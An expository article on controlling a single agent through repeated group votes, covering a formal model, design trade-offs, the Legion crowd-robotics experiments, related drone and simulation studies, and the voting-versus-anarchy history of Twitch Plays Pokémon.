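# Steering one AI agent by continuous collective voting

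## What it means to steer an agent by repeated votes

Continuous collective voting is a way for a group of people to control one agent. The people vote on what the agent should do next, the agent does it, the situation changes, and they vote again. The agent may be a computer program, a robot, a character in a video game, or a person who has agreed to follow instructions. Economists call the person an agent acts for the principal. An agent is usually thought of as having one principal, as when a lawyer acts for a client or a chatbot for a user. An agent steered by collective voting has many principals, and none of them can give it an order alone.

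*The People's Prompt* (Hermes, 2026) describes a small example from November 2026, in which about a hundred people at a talk chose what an AI agent would paint. People tapped one of four cards on their phones, a projector showed the running tally, and a graphics card a few miles away rendered the winner. The organisers allowed no free text because strangers could have used it to give the AI their own instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. According to the post's title, there were fifteen ballots. A single vote like this is close to an opinion poll, except that the agent paints the winning option. Voting becomes steering when it continues and each vote starts from the situation that the last one produced.

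### A simple model

Time runs in rounds. At the start of a round the world is in some state *s*, which covers everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next. In that state the agent has a set of possible actions, *A*(*s*). Each of the *n* principals casts a ballot, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and an aggregation rule *F* turns the ballots into one action from the set:

*a* = *F*(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ)

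The agent carries out *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Then the next round begins from *s*′.

Without the voting, the agent's task is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Each step yields a reward, a number that measures how good the step was. With one principal, the problem is to find the policy (a complete plan that gives an action for every state) with the highest expected total reward. A good policy will often accept a poor step now to reach a better position later. With many principals, each has a separate reward, and nobody chooses the policy as a whole. Instead, the actions that win the votes, state after state, together form something like a policy.

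Other formal work divides this process differently. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines a "decision mechanism" that maps a state and everyone's actions directly to the next state, which combines *F* and *P* into a single step. Keeping them separate distinguishes a bad choice by the group from an agent's failure to carry out a good one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) write an AI system as a function *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*, with an input, the stated preferences of *n* people, and an output. This function describes one round, and they then extend each term to a sequence to examine whether some group loses repeatedly. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) has no rounds. The group selects one policy at the outset, and the agent follows it.

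The Board, a website that an AI coding agent has been rebuilding since November 2025, fits the model well. The state is the site's code, the actions are the requests in the queue, and the ballots are upvotes. At noon and midnight UTC, the agent builds and publishes the top request, the votes reset, and a new round starts from the altered site. Execution is uncertain here too, as The Board's *About the reset* listed 17 failed builds and 138 shipped ideas by February 2026.

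### Actions, rules and leaders

A group can also govern an agent by voting once on rules instead of voting on its actions. In the notation above, a rule removes some actions from *A*(*s*) and leaves the choice among the rest to the agent or its owner. Most public experiments with AI have taken this approach. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, reviewed several for VentureBeat in 2024: Meta had sought public input on guardrails for its language model, OpenAI had started a project on "democratic inputs", and Anthropic had released a constitution that a representative set of Americans helped to write. Hall objected that each assembly met only once, so its members never built up expertise, and he proposed ongoing, binding votes. Those votes would still concern guardrails, and he advised against asking everyone to vote on everything. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab included AI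 agents as a topic in its 2026 industry forum, where companies hear considered public opinion but participants do not direct an agent.

Alternatively, the group can elect someone to choose the policy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* notes that one representative can stand in for millions, but voters have little influence between elections. Voting on actions gives voters constant influence but also requires constant work from them.

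Rules and actions may no longer be separate when voters can change the voting rules. In OpenChaos, a software project started in January 2026, anyone may submit a code change, including a change to the voting rules, and the project adopts the one with the most votes. Its maintainer, Max, reports in *I let the internet vote on what code gets merged weekly* that the first winning change added downvotes and the second, with a net score of 788, replaced weekly rounds with daily ones. In such a system, *F* is part of the state, so a majority in one round can change how every later majority forms.

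### The design choices

A voting round must be short enough that the action doesn't come too late, and long enough for people to look at the options. Some environments can be paused during the vote. PC Gamer's *The best moments from the history of Twitch Plays* describes a livestream audience playing a version of the action game *Dark Souls* that froze after each action while votes for the next one came in. An AI agent can also wait for votes, though it gives up most of its speed. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, quotes Anthropic's usage data showing that the median turn of its coding agent Claude Code, meaning one uninterrupted stretch of work, lasts around 45 seconds. About 960 such turns would fit in one of The Board's twelve-hour rounds. In *Open Chaos* (stefanvdw1, 2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, commenters suggested that the length of a round could depend on the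 number of participants, or that the project could drop fixed rounds and act whenever a proposal reaches a set number of votes.

People can vote on an agent's keystrokes, tasks or goals. The agent decides nothing if they vote on every keystroke, and almost everything if they vote only on goals. In the AI Village, where 27 AI agents work side by side, a goal lasts one to three weeks (Kozobarich, 2026, *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*). Nobody steers the Village by vote, but a group that voted once per goal at that pace would vote between 17 and 52 times a year. Most people could manage that, but it would be close to electing a leader, since the agent would make almost every decision between votes.

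Someone also has to draw up the options. Max found that the OpenChaos leaderboard was showing only 30 proposals when more than 40 were open, so voters could not back some of the older ones. Max fixed this immediately, without a vote.

The designer must also decide whose votes count, and for how much. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, uses the term "anonymity" for treating all voters alike. Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity always suits AI systems, since a system may affect some people far more than others. But if votes are weighted, someone has to set the weights. FablePool, a 2026 service on which an AI agent builds the software that users fund, weights users' influence by money. People vote to bring ideas to notice, but a project starts only when its backers have pledged enough credits. One research plugin had 3,200 credits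 from 59 backers. Where voting is free and open, the designer has to stop one person from voting many times, and The Board requires a CAPTCHA, a test meant to screen out bots, before every vote.

When voters can talk to one another, they can share information. On OpenChaos, for example, a contributor inspected a popular proposal to rewrite the site in the programming language Rust, found it half-finished, and told the others. But discussion also spreads enthusiasm and makes votes less independent.

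Finally, the designer must decide what happens when few people vote. The agent can do nothing until a request has enough support. Cody, the developer of Jumble Ouro, an app to which an AI agent has been adding features by popular vote since April 2026, set a minimum net score of five for a request to go ahead. The agent can also act on whatever votes there are, but then small rules matter much more. In one copy of OpenChaos, a tie goes to the newest proposal. Ties would be rare with hundreds of voters, but with only three the rule gives an advantage to whoever files last.

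### Attractions and failures

The case for repeated voting starts with consent. Voting every round lets people withdraw their support as soon as they dislike where things are going, whereas a single vote on an agent's rules gives consent, at best, to what voters could foresee at the time. Repeated voting offers the kind of control that survey respondents want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that respondents valued the efficiency of AI agents, but not at the expense of control. Voters can also reverse a bad choice in the next round, provided that the action was reversible.

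Repeated voting could also keep any single person from being in charge. Bachmann and colleagues note that a small number of decision-makers now settle most of the consequential choices in AI development, and a standing vote would spread some of that power. But whoever runs the system would still keep some of it. Their model leaves the company that runs the system out of the list of voters because the company ultimately decides what the function *f* looks like. At OpenChaos, Max similarly set the hour of the merge and decided which repairs needed no vote.

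One mathematical argument for voting is that individual errors can cancel out. Suppose one of two actions is better, and each voter independently picks it with probability 0.6. A single voter is wrong 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 such voters is wrong only about 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. As voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty, provided they judge independently and each is right more often than not. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Citizens Foundation (2024), which builds software for public consultation, also makes the point that large crowds aren't necessarily wise.

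OpenChaos shows how votes can fail to be independent. The Rust proposal gathered 458 votes, although it did not build for most of that time. The contributor who had inspected it attributed the votes to its title and wrote a working version, which got 18 votes. Hundreds of people had reacted to the same joke, so they erred in the same direction and their errors did not cancel out.

Steering an agent by repeated votes can fail in three ways. The winning actions may come from rival plans and together form an incoherent plan that serves nobody. An organised minority may take control of the agent by voting together while the rest are divided or absent. Turnout may also fall, because each vote takes time and rarely changes the result, until the few who still vote decide for everyone.

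### How close today's AI agents are

Nearly all AI agents answer to one principal. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, attribute this to training, which uses a standard chat format with a single "user" role and usually reduces human preferences to a single reward. When several people address one model, the software combines their messages under that role. The researchers tested 26 models in settings with several users, such as a chief executive and an engineer giving contradictory orders, and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable. The tests fixed each user's weight in advance, by rank when orders conflicted and equally when the agent had to schedule a meeting. The researchers left the general problem of combining preferences when weights vary between people or tasks to future work. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose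 Side Is Your Agent On?*, study agents that deal with several parties but owe loyalty to only one of them.

The closest thing in daily use to a vote on every action is a single user approving an agent's steps. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software company Cosmic, summarising a study by Anthropic, reports that about 20 percent of new users' sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40 percent by the time a user has had 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, having moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If a project's owner tires of approving each step, members of a crowd, who each have little influence, will probably tire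 sooner.

Some agents do take their next action from a public vote, and the examples from 2025 and 2026 are small or playful. Botto, an AI artist trained by weekly votes, is the most established. Other examples are The Board, Jumble Ouro, FablePool, the painting session and FeatQ, a tool advertised on Product Hunt in July 2026. FeatQ lets a product's users rank requests, and the company's coding agent picks up the top one. None of these votes controls anything that would do much harm if it went wrong.

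The Board has left the fullest record, which shows voters alternating between two plans. Its *Shipped ideas* include a request headed "My god - what have we done?", which asked for the cluttered site to be simplified. Voters passed it, but later they brought back the squeaky click sounds and the gothic styling. This kind of reversal is a sign of trouble, though it does no harm on a site that exists for fun.

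Participation seems to have fallen as well. Of the 91 lapsed requests in The Board's *Feature Graveyard*, 84 expired in November 2025 and only seven in the ten weeks after that. Part of the drop may reflect a faster schedule, since the site began with one build a day and more frequent builds leave fewer requests to lapse. Other signs of decline are harder to attribute to the schedule. In one winning request, someone wondered "if there's even anybody here anymore". When the queue ran empty, the agent began to file its own ideas, and The Board still had one up for voting in March 2026. Early proposals to give the agent two votes per round, or a veto, had lapsed for lack of support, but a later proposal telling it to upvote its own ideas succeeded. When few people vote, the agent's vote could decide the round.

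### What games, robots and DAOs can stand in for

There is little evidence from AI agents, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Games have a state that everyone can see, a short list of moves and an agreed measure of success, so an observer can tell whether the crowd is following a coherent plan. In chess, an observer can also grade each move. But the players risk nothing, a lost game can be restarted, and some people join to disrupt the game. Robots add the problem of delay, because a wheeled robot keeps moving while the votes arrive.

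In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), votes recorded on a blockchain control the funds and rules, usually with one vote per tradable token. Unlike games, DAOs put real money at stake and leave a public record that lets researchers measure turnout and the concentration of power over years. But their voting rounds tend to last days, and many of their decisions are separate grants or settings rather than steps in one course of action, so DAOs are better evidence about capture and turnout than about coherence.

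Neither source covers a modern AI agent's open-ended set of actions. A game pad limits voters to a dozen buttons, but they could ask a coding agent for anything they can describe in a sentence. Every round therefore needs a shortlist of actions to vote on, and the agent will often be best placed to write it.

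## Legion: a crowd driving a robot and filling in a spreadsheet

Legion lets several strangers operate one computer program together over the internet. Lasecki, Murray and colleagues introduced it in *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (2011). They hoped assistive robots could do most of their work automatically and call on a crowd for new tasks. Legion works on anything that appears in a window on a screen, so they tested it on a spreadsheet as well as on a robot. In both tests they compared voting on each action with other ways of sharing control.

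The owner of the computer draws a box around part of the screen, describes the task in ordinary language, lists the keys that workers may press, and sets a price. Legion recruits workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and streams live video of the boxed area to them. Each worker presses keys and clicks as if they were the only one in control. Software on a server, called the input mediator, selects which inputs to pass on to the owner's computer. The mediator serves as the aggregation rule, and the robot or spreadsheet program is the agent.

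The workers are only partly principals. They have a say in what the agent does, but it acts for the owner, who sets the goal and pays them. They have reason to disagree only about how to reach that goal, so their votes should be easier to combine than those of people who want different things.

### Five ways to combine input

The simplest mediator, solo, gives control to a single worker. The mob mediator passes on every worker's inputs in the order they arrive, so popular actions prevail because workers enter them more often.

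Vote divides time into rounds of one second. At the end of each round, Legion takes each worker's latest input as a ballot, adds up the weights of the workers behind each action, and carries out the action with the largest total. Then it updates the weights. If worker *i* has weight *wᵢ* in this round, the weight in the next round is

*wᵢ*(next) = *α* · *wᵢ* + (1 − *α*) · *Sᵢ* / *N*

Here *Sᵢ* is the combined weight of everyone who chose the same action as worker *i*, including *i*. *N* is the number of people who voted, and *α* is a constant below 1. Suppose *α* is 0.8 and three workers each have a weight of 0.5. If two press forward and one presses left, the weights of the two who agree fall to about 0.47, and the third worker's weight falls to about 0.43. One round changes little, but a worker who keeps differing from the majority gradually loses influence. The effect of an old disagreement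 fades because each update multiplies it by *α*.

Leader puts one worker in direct control for a round, and that worker's inputs go through at once. Legion chooses whoever has the highest weight when the round begins. For this mediator, the weight depends on how closely a worker's mix of actions resembles the crowd's. Legion works out what share of a worker's inputs went to each action, does the same for the whole crowd, and treats the two lists of shares as vectors, **a**ᵢ and **c**. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

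score = (**a**ᵢ · **c**) / (‖**a**ᵢ‖ ‖**c**‖)

The score is 1 if the proportions match and 0 if the worker and the crowd have no action in common. If 60% of the crowd's inputs are forward, 20% left and 20% right, a worker who presses only forward scores 0.90, and one who presses only left scores 0.30. This score replaces *Sᵢ* / *N* in the update. The arrangement resembles delegation, which DAOs also use, except that nobody deliberately chooses the delegate.

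Leader might work well because one person is in charge, or because Legion picks that person well. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a method called active, which puts a random worker in charge. That worker keeps control until they give no input for five rounds in a row, and then Legion picks another at random.

### Driving the robot

The robot was a Rovio, a webcam on wheels that cannot steer itself and drifts badly to the left. The crowd had to drive it into a tea kettle a few feet away, around objects that blocked the direct path. The researchers ran ten trials with each mediator and stopped any trial that lasted more than ten minutes. As a baseline, three local students each drove the course three times, taking 46.3 seconds on average.

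| Mediator | Successful trials | Mean time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 4 of 10 | 56.0 seconds |
| Mob | 8 of 10 | 205.8 seconds |
| Vote | 8 of 10 | 232.4 seconds |
| Active | 10 of 10 | 165.7 seconds |
| Leader | 10 of 10 | 101.7 seconds |

Solo usually failed because a worker who did not finish quickly would disconnect, and no one took over. Active and leader solve that problem by replacing workers who stop. Leader was also significantly faster than active, which suggests that choosing the worker by agreement helped. In one active trial, the worker in control drove back and forth near the kettle without reaching it.

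The success rates alone are weak evidence against voting. If two failures fell at random among twenty trials, both would land in the same group of ten 47% of the time. The times differ more, with vote taking more than twice as long as leader. Lasecki and colleagues thought that the crowd could not keep to a consistent strategy with either vote or mob, and that issuing so few actions hurt vote further. In a separate test, workers took 0.85 seconds on average to type a letter that appeared on the screen. With vote, an input that late could then wait up to another second before it counted. Mob has no such wait but was almost as slow, so the length of the round can't be the whole explanation.

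The crowd was also very small. Each trial had between one and 14 voters, but on average only 3.1 voted in each round. With so few votes, one late key press can change the winner.

Two later papers differ on how much the crowd added. Bigham, Lasecki and Wobbrock (2015), in *Target Acquisition and the Crowd Actor*, concluded that the leader method did better than the individual workers but could not beat experts. Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn (2015), in *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics*, argued that choosing the person who agrees most with the crowd means choosing the most average person, so the group can never do better than that person. Both could be right if most of the gain came from replacing workers who left. The few solo workers who finished were faster than the crowd using the leader method, although they may have been the best drivers.

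### Paying people to agree

Workers earned five cents if the crowd completed the task, and up to ten cents more depending on how closely they agreed with the crowd and how long the task took. A meter showed them their current agreement. In early tests the page also showed which action the crowd had chosen. Workers learned to copy it to raise their scores, and the quality of their input fell, so the researchers stopped showing the chosen action.

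The bonus for consistency gave people a reason to guess what others would press instead of judging for themselves. That should have made the crowd more consistent, but the inconsistency with vote arose anyway. The bonus may also have discouraged good ideas. A robot sometimes has to move away from its goal to get round a barrier, and the first worker to see this will disagree with everyone else and lose both influence and money.

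Payment did not keep everyone voting, either. Several workers emailed the researchers to say that the interface seemed to ignore them even though they had followed the instructions. The researchers suspected that people who felt ignored quit earlier.

### Filling in the spreadsheet

For the spreadsheet test, the crowd had to copy a table from a picture of a whiteboard into a Google spreadsheet. A trial succeeded only if every label and number was correct. The researchers ran ten trials with each of vote, active and leader. Vote never succeeded, while active and leader each succeeded nine times. Leader averaged 78 seconds and active averaged 100, but the difference was not statistically significant.

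Luck can hardly explain a gap of nine successes to none. If nine successes fell at random among twenty trials, all of them would land in the same group of ten only about once in 8,400 times. The slow pace of voting doesn't explain the gap either. A mediator that issues one input per second can issue 600 in ten minutes. If the table had needed more than that, the leaders would have had to type nearly eight keys a second.

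A more likely reason is that people copying the same table rarely press the same key in the same second. If two workers are typing the same word but one is at the first letter and the other at the third, Legion counts their votes as disagreement, and a worker who starts with the numbers disagrees with both. Even clicks on the same cell can count as different votes, because the grid Legion divides the screen into doesn't follow the spreadsheet's cells. With a handful of voters and dozens of possible keys, the winning key may have only one vote, and the typed text can mix letters from different words.

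The robot's controls made agreement easier, because two people who wanted to drive forward pressed the same key, even if they pressed it at different times. Voting on the spreadsheet might have worked better if each option had been a larger piece of work, such as filling in one column. Someone would then have had to carry out the winning option without a vote on every key.

### Going left or right round an obstacle

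Lasecki and colleagues illustrate a problem with voting using a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. If the crowd is closely divided, small changes in who votes, or in their weights, can send the robot left in one round and right in the next. Each move has the most support at the time, but the sequence may match no individual's plan, and the robot may hit the obstacle that everyone wanted to avoid.

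Suppose five people are steering. Three want to go left and two want to go right, and a random three of the five vote in each round. Right wins only when both of its supporters vote, which happens in three of the ten possible groups of three. So right wins 30% of rounds and left wins 70%. Over four rounds, the chance that left wins every time is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance that right does is 0.3⁴, or just under 1%. In the other 75% of runs, the robot gets a mixture of directions.

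Nobody changes their mind in this example. The switching comes entirely from incomplete turnout, since left would win every round if all five people voted. Full turnout would not always prevent incoherent plans, because theorems on voting over plans show that steady majorities can also choose steps that fit together badly. A larger crowd helps if one side has a clear majority. If 101 voters are drawn at random each round from a very large crowd that splits 60 to 40, about 8% of four-round runs would mix directions. If the crowd splits 51 to 49, about 86% would.

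The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real people watch where the robot is going. After two steps to the left, the left-hand route is shorter, and people who preferred the right may change their votes. Legion's weights would also reduce the minority's influence over time. But a single left voter would need more than twice the weight of each right voter to outvote two of them. And after a step left and a step right, the crowd faces the original choice again, with the robot closer to the obstacle if it has been rolling forward.

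A leader who stays in control for all four rounds avoids the mixture. So does a random worker, though two times in five that worker would take the route that most people didn't want. When both routes are good, finishing either one matters more than following the majority. A new leader can still change the plan, so the researchers suggested software that groups workers by the strategy they seem to be following, which would make a replacement likely to continue the same one. They also suggested passing on everyone's input most of the time and switching to a leader where the crowd might split.

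*Introducing Shared Character Control to Existing Video Games*, by Loparev, Lasecki and colleagues, adapted the leader method for friends and strangers sharing one game character in the same room. In both a puzzle game and an action game, players rated it significantly higher than a mediator that passed on everyone's input. Some groups also choose a leader without software. In a longer session, four players got stuck, agreed to let one person handle the difficult stretch, and then went back to sharing control. Unlike Legion's workers, they could talk to one another.

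Legion's workers also had no way to show how sure they were. In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), people drove two simulated robots, judged which responded faster, and rated their confidence. The researchers then paired participants' answers by computer. When a pair disagreed, taking the more confident answer was more accurate than taking the better performer's. That question had a right answer, though, and confidence is less useful when a crowd is choosing between two good routes. People competing for control would also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

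The obstacle is only an illustration, because the researchers designed the robot's course so that workers could follow only one general path. The spreadsheet is better evidence that rival plans get mixed, because people could fill it in using different orders. However, the huge number of possible inputs would have caused trouble even if everyone had followed the same order.

### A crowd flying a drone

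Salisbury and colleagues tested Legion's leader method again and reached a different conclusion. In their test, 480 Mechanical Turk workers steered a simulated drone. The researchers paid them for voting, whether or not their votes helped. On average, 4.4 people voted in each two-second period. One course was a figure of eight marked by thirteen rings, so the best path was known in advance.

The researchers' weighted majority method recounted the votes after every key press rather than at the end of a round, using each person's latest vote from the past two seconds. This kept the drone about 10 centimetres closer to the ideal path than leader did. The researchers also adapted the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each rank earns points. They derived a ranking from a single key press by assuming that someone who presses forward likes backward least. Their software counted votes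 for moving and turning separately so the drone could do both at once, which made it 1.8 seconds faster between rings than with leader.

The leader method did badly because the person in charge was often slow. The drone received no commands for 12.5 seconds of every minute, significantly longer than with any other method. In a second course, walls appeared in front of the drone as it flew down a corridor. In one recorded run, control passed from an idle leader to one who did not react to the new wall, and then to one who steered away from it. Workers also pressed fewer keys with the leader method than with the others, which the researchers thought was possibly because most people's input seemed to have no effect.

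These results count against the leader method as a general solution, but they don't refute the explanation based on rival plans, because neither course offered a choice of route. The figure of eight had one route, and each wall in the corridor left only one of four sections open. Salisbury and colleagues expected voting to struggle when two paths were equally good, and expected a leader to avoid that problem.

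Leader also requires trust, because it briefly gives one anonymous person complete control. A misbehaving leader's weight will fall, but the robot may hit something first. Lasecki and colleagues accepted that where mistakes have serious consequences, it may be better to act more slowly and reliably. With only three or four people voting, two who coordinated could win many rounds and raise each other's agreement scores until one of them became leader. Neither team planted saboteurs to measure this risk. The system's owner can also take over in Legion's "co-pilot" mode, which gives them a weight so high that they always lead while they are at the controls.

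### Does speed matter more than the voting method?

The choice of aggregation method seems minor in a recent simulation study, *Speed Over Strategy* (Song, 2026). Song simulated crowds, including some saboteurs, steering an agent along set paths: a circle, a square, a figure of eight and a zigzag. The main measure was tracking error, how far the agent strayed from where it should have been. Across 8,010 runs, the agent's speed accounted for 46% to 97% of the variation in tracking error, and the aggregation method for only 2% to 29%. Methods that moved the agent at the same effective speed did not differ significantly in performance.

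Speed matters because votes arrive late. If a correction takes one second, an agent moving at five metres per second travels five metres before it responds. The best speed was about two metres per second for the circle but one or less for the square, because late votes cause more error at sharp corners. Extra voters could do little about the delay. With 30% saboteurs and a speed of five metres per second, increasing the crowd from five to 200 cut the error by 28.5% on the circle but by only 2.6% on the zigzag. Song therefore advises designers to set the speed first and then add participants until more no longer help. The share of the variation that speed accounts for depends partly on the speeds and methods simulated, and a wider range of speeds would usually increase it.

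Deciding how long to wait for votes is part of the same problem. Bigham and colleagues combined the mouse clicks of 200 people aiming at targets. Accepting the first click was 33.8% faster than the average individual but produced 67.6% more errors. Waiting for a few clicks, but not all, beat even the best individual. *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) describes a game that adjusts the length of each round as inputs arrive and gives more weight to reliable players. Both changes led to higher scores than fixed rounds with equal votes.

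The simulation and Legion's results are compatible because they concern different kinds of disagreement. On a set path, everyone except the saboteurs wants the agent to be in the same place, so errors to the left and right largely cancel out. Loparev and colleagues describe an early example in which people used a robot arm to move a Ouija pointer through a maze. The software averaged their movements, and they finished faster together than alone. But when an obstacle can be passed on either side, some people may steer left and others right, and averaging their choices can send the agent straight into it.

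The speed result may explain much of what happened with the robot and the drone. Legion's vote issued at most one action per second, and the drone's leaders often issued none. But speed cannot explain the spreadsheet, which stayed still while people voted and gave them time for 600 inputs. To test the two explanations directly, researchers would need to give a crowd two equally good routes and compare voting with a leader at the same speed. The robot, the drone and the simulated agent all had a single route to follow.

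An AI agent that waits for its votes is much like the spreadsheet. The Board's website, for example, stays as it is while people vote on the next change. Delay slows such an agent without making it less accurate, but its voters still have to keep to one plan.

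## Twitch Plays Pokémon: a crowd choosing between voting and direct control

Twitch Plays Pokémon was an event in February 2014 in which a crowd jointly controlled one character in a video game. An anonymous programmer ran it on Twitch, a website where people watch live video of games. The game was *Pokémon Red*, in which a player explores a map, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to win turn-based battles. Anyone with a free account could type a command such as "left" into the channel's chat, and software passed it to the game. *Let's Play My Way* (Lessel, Mauderer and colleagues, 2017) reports 1.1 million players and 122 million commands, with a peak of 121,000 people playing at once.

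The game needs only seven commands: four directions, two action buttons, and "start", which opens a menu. One person takes 26 hours on average to finish it. Kirwan (2024), in *An investigation into how distributed creative communities engage in the creative process*, puts the crowd's time at 16 days and 7 hours, about 15 times as long. The crowd was slower partly because the video reached viewers 20 to 30 seconds late, so they often chose commands for a position the character had already left.

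Unlike Legion's workers, the players had no employer to set the task or pay them. Most wanted to finish the game, but some joined to disrupt it.

### How "anarchy" worked

For the first five days there was no voting. The software tried to carry out every command in the order it arrived, a method that players later called anarchy. This method resembled Legion's mob mediator, but with thousands of people typing, most commands had no effect. The game ignored commands that arrived while the character was still performing another action, and according to *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* (2019), the software also skipped many commands to clear its queue.

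The result was close to drawing one command at random from all those people were sending. If 70% of the commands were "right" and 10% were "down", the character went right about 70% of the time and down about 10%. Social choice theorists call a similar rule random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen voter decides each round. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, however, people who typed more often had more chances to decide.

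### Fifteen hours on the ledge

On the third day the crowd reached a path beside a series of ledges. The character can drop off a ledge but can't climb back up, so one "down" at the wrong moment means walking back around to try again. The crowd took more than 15 hours to get through, though the best route takes less than two minutes. It got past the hardest stretch once, but lost a battle just beyond it and had to start the whole area again.

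In *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, Aleta and Moreno (2019) analysed this passage using public chat logs, which begin about 32 hours into the game. They grouped the players by how many commands each had sent in the area; 46% had sent only one or two, and 5% had sent more than 25. The mix of commands changed over time in much the same way in every group, so casual players seem to have steered much like committed ones.

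The researchers then built a Markov model with a delay, in which a state is the character's position plus the direction it faces. Their 2018 preprint, *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game*, gives 467 positions and four directions, for a total of 1,868 states. The probability of moving from state *x*ₘ to *x*ₘ₊₁ depends on *x*ₘ₋ₙ, the state *n* steps earlier, instead of *x*ₘ, because the players could see the earlier state and not the present one.

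If every player sends the best command for the picture on the screen, the simulated character never gets out with a 25-second delay. Players still see it approaching a corner after it has passed, so they keep pressing "right". When they see the mistake, their correction also comes too late, and the character goes round in a loop.

Aleta and Moreno next simulated 100 players at each step. The "herd" sent the best command for the delayed picture, others pressed buttons at random, and "griefers", who play to annoy everyone else, pressed only "down". With 1% random players and no griefers, getting out took almost 3,000 hours on average. The time fell quickly as the share of random players rose, and was shortest at around 40%. Griefers usually slowed the crowd, but when there were few random players they could speed it up, because they also broke the loop. Delays of 20 and 30 seconds gave similar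 results.

Aleta and Moreno conclude that players who departed from the average behaviour made it possible to get past the ledge. Their model supports this in a limited sense, because a crowd that reacts in unison to delayed video gets stuck, and almost any variation can free it. But random players help much less than players who allow for the delay. Some real players tried to allow for it, but the logs from this stretch give times only to the minute, so these players can't be distinguished from people who were making mistakes. Griefers were easier to spot. Among the most active players, 7% sent "down" unusually often, and 1% sent it more than half the time.

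Variation helped only because anarchy mode sometimes carries out an unpopular command. If the crowd had voted at the same pace, a herd of 60% would have won every round against the 40% who pressed buttons at random, and the character would have stayed in its loop.

Delay should do more harm as a crowd grows, because more people respond to the same picture before any of them sees the result. *A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (Chen, 2014) models this by assuming that a duplicate of a correct command undoes it. In its example, players are right 99% of the time, take ten seconds on average to send a command, and see its effect after 0.15 seconds. Nineteen players finish about seven times faster than one, but more than 46 may never finish. The real delay was far longer, and with a delay of 25 seconds, the formula gives an infinite expected time for just two players. A crowd of thousands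 did finish, so the assumption about duplicates must be too harsh, since an extra "right" in an open field, for example, does little damage.

### The start9 protest

On the sixth day, the crowd had been stuck for nearly 24 hours in a maze where floor tiles push the character around. The programmer took the game offline and brought it back with a voting system, later called democracy. The software counted commands in ten-second windows, soon cut to five, and carried out only the most popular command from each. FEE's *Exploring Anarchy and Democracy on a Gameboy* (2014), written that week, gives a window of 20 seconds, so the length may have changed again. Players could also combine up to nine button presses in one command, such as "left2down3".

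Many players objected to the voting system by voting for "start9", which pressed the start button nine times, opening and closing the menu while the character stood still. Within about three minutes, these votes rose from four a minute to more than 300. The protest stalled the game for over eight minutes, and the programmer withdrew the system.

The protesters didn't need a majority, because the most popular command won however small its share. If everyone else had split evenly among the seven buttons, a group of just over one eighth of the voters would have won every round. Combined commands could split the vote further, since people who all wanted to go right might type "right", "right2" or "right3". The delay didn't hinder the protesters either, because they could repeat start9 wherever the character was, while everyone else had to guess its position and agree on a new command each time.

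Under anarchy (direct control), a group that sends an eighth of the commands gets about an eighth of the actions. Under democracy (voting), the same group, if it votes together, gets every action unless a larger group agrees on a different command, in which case it gets none. Voting therefore protects a crowd against scattered troublemakers but lets organised ones take control when the other votes are split.

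The protesters were probably few. In the chat logs that Kirwan counted, start9 made up less than 2% of game commands on the day of the first protest. This daily figure understates their strength at the height of the protest, because they acted in short bursts. The logs contain only about a tenth of the 122 million commands reported for the event, so they are more reliable for shares than for totals.

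Start9 votes returned when the game went back to democracy. People were still sending them ten days after the first protest, although fewer than 10% of these people had taken part in it. Aleta and Moreno explain this with social identity theory, which holds that people who identify with a group adopt its norms. In their account, newcomers who sided with anarchy saw others sending start9 and did the same.

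### Voting on whether to vote

Two hours after withdrawing the voting system, the programmer restored it as an option. Players voted by typing "democracy" or "anarchy", and an on-screen meter showed democracy's share of the votes. The game switched to democracy when the share rose above 75% and back to anarchy when it fell below 25%. The programmer later changed these thresholds to 80% and 50%. A quarter of the votes had been enough to keep either mode in place, but now keeping anarchy took only a fifth and keeping democracy took half.

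Nearly 400,000 people voted on the mode. Of these, 54% voted only for democracy, 28% voted only for anarchy, and 18% voted at least once for each. Democracy had almost twice as many consistent supporters as anarchy, but even with everyone who had voted both ways, it would have had 72%, short of either threshold. Supporters of anarchy also seem to have voted more often, since democracy received only about 52% of the mode votes in Kirwan's logs. The crowd played most of the game under anarchy.

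Democracy could win only when its supporters turned out in unusually large numbers. Aleta and Moreno read the position of the meter from video recordings, compared it with the chat, and found that each switch to democracy followed a surge in votes. After winning, democracy's supporters stopped voting on the mode and started playing, and the smaller group that preferred anarchy took control back. Few people changed their minds, and the share of voters moving from anarchy to democracy always stayed below 5%.

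On the ninth day, the crowd reached the Safari Zone, an area that removes the character after 500 steps. Supporters of democracy lost control there several times before they learned to keep voting on the mode while they played, which let them stay in control for longer. Their votes later fell again, but the meter barely moved, probably because supporters of anarchy had accepted that the crowd needed democracy to get through the area. As soon as the crowd got through, many voters switched from democracy to anarchy.

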